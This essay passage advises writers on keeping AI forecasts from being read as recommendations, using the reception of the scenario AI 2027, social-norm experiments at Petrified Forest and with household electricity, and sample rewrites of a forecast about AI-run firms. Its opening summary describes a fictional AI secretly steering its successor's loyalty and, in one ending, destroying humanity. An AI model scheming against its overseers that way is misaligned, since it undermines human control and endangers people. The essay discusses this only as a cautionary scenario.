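*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a race between OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and a Chinese rival. By September 2027, OpenBrain's latest AI does better AI research than any human and is secretly working to make its successor loyal to itself. Researchers catch it, and a committee of company leaders and officials must decide what to do. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain carries on and AI eventually wipes out humanity. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down, OpenBrain builds safer systems, and people keep control, though a very small group of them holds enormous power.

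*AI 2027* states in three places on its website that the story is not a recommendation: in the introduction, where the endings divide, and after the slowdown ending. In a footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues add that "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". They wrote the race ending first because it seemed most plausible to them, then looked for a more hopeful one that could start from the same events.

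But Kokotajlo and colleagues also say they think slowing down is a better choice than racing, although they reject many of the later decisions in the slowdown ending. The website colors the race ending red and the slowdown ending green. Readers can therefore correctly conclude that the writers would want OpenBrain to slow down, but they have no good reason to conclude that the writers would want the president to shut down OpenBrain's American competitors and sell their computers to OpenBrain, as happens later in that ending. The words "not a recommendation" do not help readers tell which of these conclusions is right.

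In *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a critic writes that, whatever the intention, the scenario "is broadly received" as a recommendation, and as a cautionary tale about China more than about unsafe AI. The critic's main evidence is an interview in which Ross Douthat asked Vice President JD Vance, who had read the scenario, whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, and wondered whether a pause would leave Americans "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Another commenter replied that Washington had seen new technology as a contest with China for over a decade, so it was an achievement that Vance would consider a pause at all. Vance may have found a reason to race in the scenario or already had one, but the interview does not show that he thought Kokotajlo and colleagues liked the race.

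Other readers treated the story as a forecast and argued about its accuracy. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* calls the race ending the only realistic one and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the other. A critic in Reboot's *The future is constructed not predicted* saw a chain of "therefore"s leading to everyone's death, and was reminded of competitive debating, where one team says that passing a law will kill everyone and the other says that not passing it will.

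The title *AI 2027* misled people about the date. Kokotajlo and colleagues considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to arrive, but this is compatible with thinking it will probably arrive later. If, to use invented numbers, the chance were 25 percent for 2027, 20 percent for 2028, 15 percent for 2029 and 40 percent spread over later years, 2027 would be the most likely year, but there would be a 75 percent chance of a longer wait. Kokotajlo's own median estimate had already moved to 2028 before publication. Alexander explained in *Introducing AI 2027* that they kept the original year because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely one and because "it would be annoying to change". In November 2025 they added a note to the website "to prevent misunderstandings".

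The introduction to the PDF edition does not include the sentence about recommendations, so someone who received the scenario as a file could start reading without that warning.

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published its advice separately from its earlier scenario, in *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", which it introduced as "a recommendation, not a prediction". In the plan, the United States and China agree to a slowdown that each can verify, which delays superintelligence until 2040. Reporters understood the distinction. Axios' *First look* (2026) called the plan a "prescription", Semafor wrote that the group was "advocating" cooperation, and both described the earlier scenario as a prediction.

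### Stolen wood and household electricity

Arizona's Petrified Forest National Park used to warn visitors that thieves were taking 14 tons of petrified wood a year, "mostly a small piece at a time". In *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006) suspected that such warnings backfire, because visitors also learn from them that stealing is common. They put 20 pieces of wood along each of three paths, posted a sign at the start of each path, and counted the missing pieces two hours later. They repeated this over five weekends with four different signs, and 2,655 visitors took part without knowing it.

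| What the sign told visitors | Pieces taken | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Please don't remove the wood | 5 of 300 | 1.7% |
| Please leave the wood in the park | 16 of 300 | 5.3% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | 15 of 300 | 5.0% |
| Many past visitors have removed the wood | 19 of 240 | 7.9% |

Visitors took wood almost five times as often when the sign said that many others had done so as when it asked them not to. The request beginning "please don't" also worked much better than a positively worded request for the same thing. Cialdini and colleagues think people pay more attention to negative wording, but the "please don't" sign also showed a thief's hand under a red circle and bar.

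These results rest on only 55 stolen pieces. The difference between the two signs about past visitors could easily be due to chance, and the statistical tests did not account for the possibility that one visitor may have taken several pieces. The researchers had no path without a sign, so they could not tell whether the worst sign encouraged theft or just failed to discourage it. The park's managers kept their old warning. Visitors had told rangers that learning how much was stolen would make them less likely to steal.

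Wesley Schultz and colleagues tested a similar idea in "The Constructive, Destructive, and Reconstructive Power of Social Norms" (2007). They left notes at about 290 homes in San Marcos, California, showing each household its own electricity use and its neighbors' average. Households above the average cut their use by 1.22 kilowatt-hours a day, while those below it increased theirs by 0.89, as though the average were a target. Some notes also had a hand-drawn face, smiling for low use and frowning for high use. Low users who got a smiling face increased their use by only 0.24 kilowatt-hours a day, too little to distinguish from no change.

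Telling people what others do can apparently make them more likely to do it, and a brief sign of approval or disapproval can reduce this effect. An executive who reads that rivals are handing their decisions to AI might feel a similar pull. But a frowning face will do little to deter an executive who fears losing customers, and most people who read about AI don't run a company. Both experiments also measured what people did, not what they thought the writer of the sign or note wanted, and the park's disapproval of theft was already obvious.

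Cialdini and colleagues also point out that fewer than 5 percent of visitors took wood, so the park could truthfully have said that nearly everyone leaves it alone. A writer about to claim that "everyone" is giving AI control should likewise check whether that is true. If most firms still have people make their important decisions, the writer should say so.

### Rewriting the sentence about firms

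Suppose a writer believes the following forecast and dreads it:

> Firms that let AI make their decisions will outcompete firms that do not.

The cheapest improvement is to put the value judgment next to the forecast:

> I fear that firms that let AI make their decisions will outcompete firms that do not. People harmed by those decisions would have nobody to appeal to.

"I fear that" is short enough that a reporter who quotes the sentence will probably include it. Readers are more likely to miss a disclaimer placed elsewhere, as Wilson found when he put his in a magazine instead of his book. The second sentence gives the writer's reason, so anyone who disagrees can argue with it. The smiling faces offer some indirect support for placing the judgment beside the fact. "I fear" clearly tells readers what the writer feels, but whether it changes what they do about AI is unknown.

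Next, the writer can give a probability and say what would make the forecast fail:

> I put the chance at 90 percent if the law stays as it is, but 10 percent if it requires a person to approve every major decision.

Suppose a writer thinks an outcome is 90 percent likely without a particular law and 10 percent likely with it. If the law has a 25 percent chance of passing, the overall probability is 0.75 × 90 + 0.25 × 10 = 70 percent. That figure is accurate, but on its own it hides how much depends on the law. One reason to state the conditions is that people may be more willing to accept a loss they think is certain, as Laurin's experiments with traffic laws suggest, though that evidence is thin. The better reason is that readers who want to prevent the outcome need to know what it depends on.

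The writer should also explain the forecast by incentives that people could change, if those really are the cause:

> Investors reward firms that cut costs quickly, and firms rarely pay for the harm their AI does to other people.

Explanations such as "because AI is smarter" or "because natural selection favors it" would make the outcome sound like a fact of nature, and experiments by Tworek and Cimpian suggest that this slightly raises approval. But if the writer thinks AI would win under any rules because its decisions are better, honesty requires that kind of explanation.

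So far only firms and investors appear in the argument. Naming the people who could choose otherwise makes it harder to hear the forecast as fate:

> A board that refuses may lose its customers, but a legislature can set the same rule for every firm.

The advice to name the people who make the choices rests more on logic than on evidence. A reader can't hold anyone responsible for an outcome that "the market" or "competition" brings about. But naming people is not always enough. *AI 2027* has a committee decide humanity's future by a margin of two votes, and the critic in Reboot still read it as a chain of inevitable events.

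Because the forecast mentions who will win, some readers will take it as advice to firms. The writer can label that advice as conditional and then give the real recommendation:

> If a board cares only about market share, its best move is to let AI decide, which is why I want legislatures to change the law.

The condition comes first so that nobody can quote the advice without it unless they cut the sentence in half. Hendrycks's remark that "rational actors may take this risk" would have been less likely to be taken for approval if it had started with a similar condition. Elqayam and colleagues studied how people move from claims about causes to claims about what someone ought to do, but they did not test whether such a condition helps.

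A title like "AI-Run Firms Will Win" makes the outcome sound certain and may also sound like approval. "How Competition Could Push People Out of Business Decisions, and How to Prevent It" is duller but shows that the writer wants to prevent this. The only evidence on titles comes from individual cases. Hendrycks's title *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* struck readers as ominous without making them think he approved, and *AI 2027* misled people about a date. Titles may therefore do more to exaggerate a writer's certainty than to suggest approval.

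The new version is several times as long as the original, and a headline or social media post may have room only for its first sentence, which is a good reason to put the judgment there. Writers should also test their drafts by giving two versions to different groups and asking each what the writer expects, wants and advises. Asking readers whether a draft seems clear is not enough, because they may misjudge how it affects them, as the visitors to the Petrified Forest may have misjudged how a sign would affect them.

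### What could go wrong

A writer who has called an outcome a disaster may find it harder to notice evidence that it is unlikely or not so bad. Settling the forecast before writing about whether the outcome is good or bad should help, and so should asking someone with different values to check the forecast.

Forecasts like Hanson's are also useful, because people who may have to live through a bad outcome need to know what it would be like. Requiring forecasters to condemn whatever they predict would enforce the taboo he complained about. An author in his position can write, "I am not asking whether this would be good," but then has to leave out both reassurance and alarm, or readers will have reason to doubt that statement.

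Moral language can also make a forecast look partisan. Someone who would welcome AI-run firms may dismiss the 90 percent forecast as propaganda if the writer says "I fear". It may help to name a loss that people on both the left and the right care about, such as having nobody to appeal to. If readers want only the numbers, the writer can publish the advice separately, as the AI Futures Project did, and link it to the forecast.

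Some people will ignore any disclaimer. Dawkins put one in his first chapter and still had to defend himself. Others will disbelieve it, sometimes with good reason, because the rest of the text conflicts with it. Hanson said he was only describing the em world but tried to make parts of it less frightening. Kokotajlo and colleagues gave *AI 2027* a green ending that they say they do not recommend. In such cases, a more specific disclaimer would work better than a more prominent one. Kokotajlo and colleagues could have listed which of the committee's decisions they supported. A hostile critic might still have ignored the list, but other readers could have used it to correct the critic.

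The worst mistake would be to soften a forecast until the writer no longer believes it. Someone who thinks an outcome has a 95 percent chance should not write that it "could" happen, even if "will almost certainly" sounds like resignation. Adding a condition can also make a forecast sound too weak. If the writer of the passage about firms thinks the law has only a 2 percent chance of changing, the overall probability is about 88 percent, and "unless the law changes" sounds much more hopeful than it should. The writer should give the 2 percent as well.

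A writer can recommend a plan while admitting that it is unlikely to happen and could still end in catastrophe. Rodriguez and Cox report that Kokotajlo and his coauthors give Plan A, or something like it, only a 5 to 20 percent chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. He recommends it anyway, telling Axios that "it's still good to recommend what would actually be good", even to people who probably won't listen.
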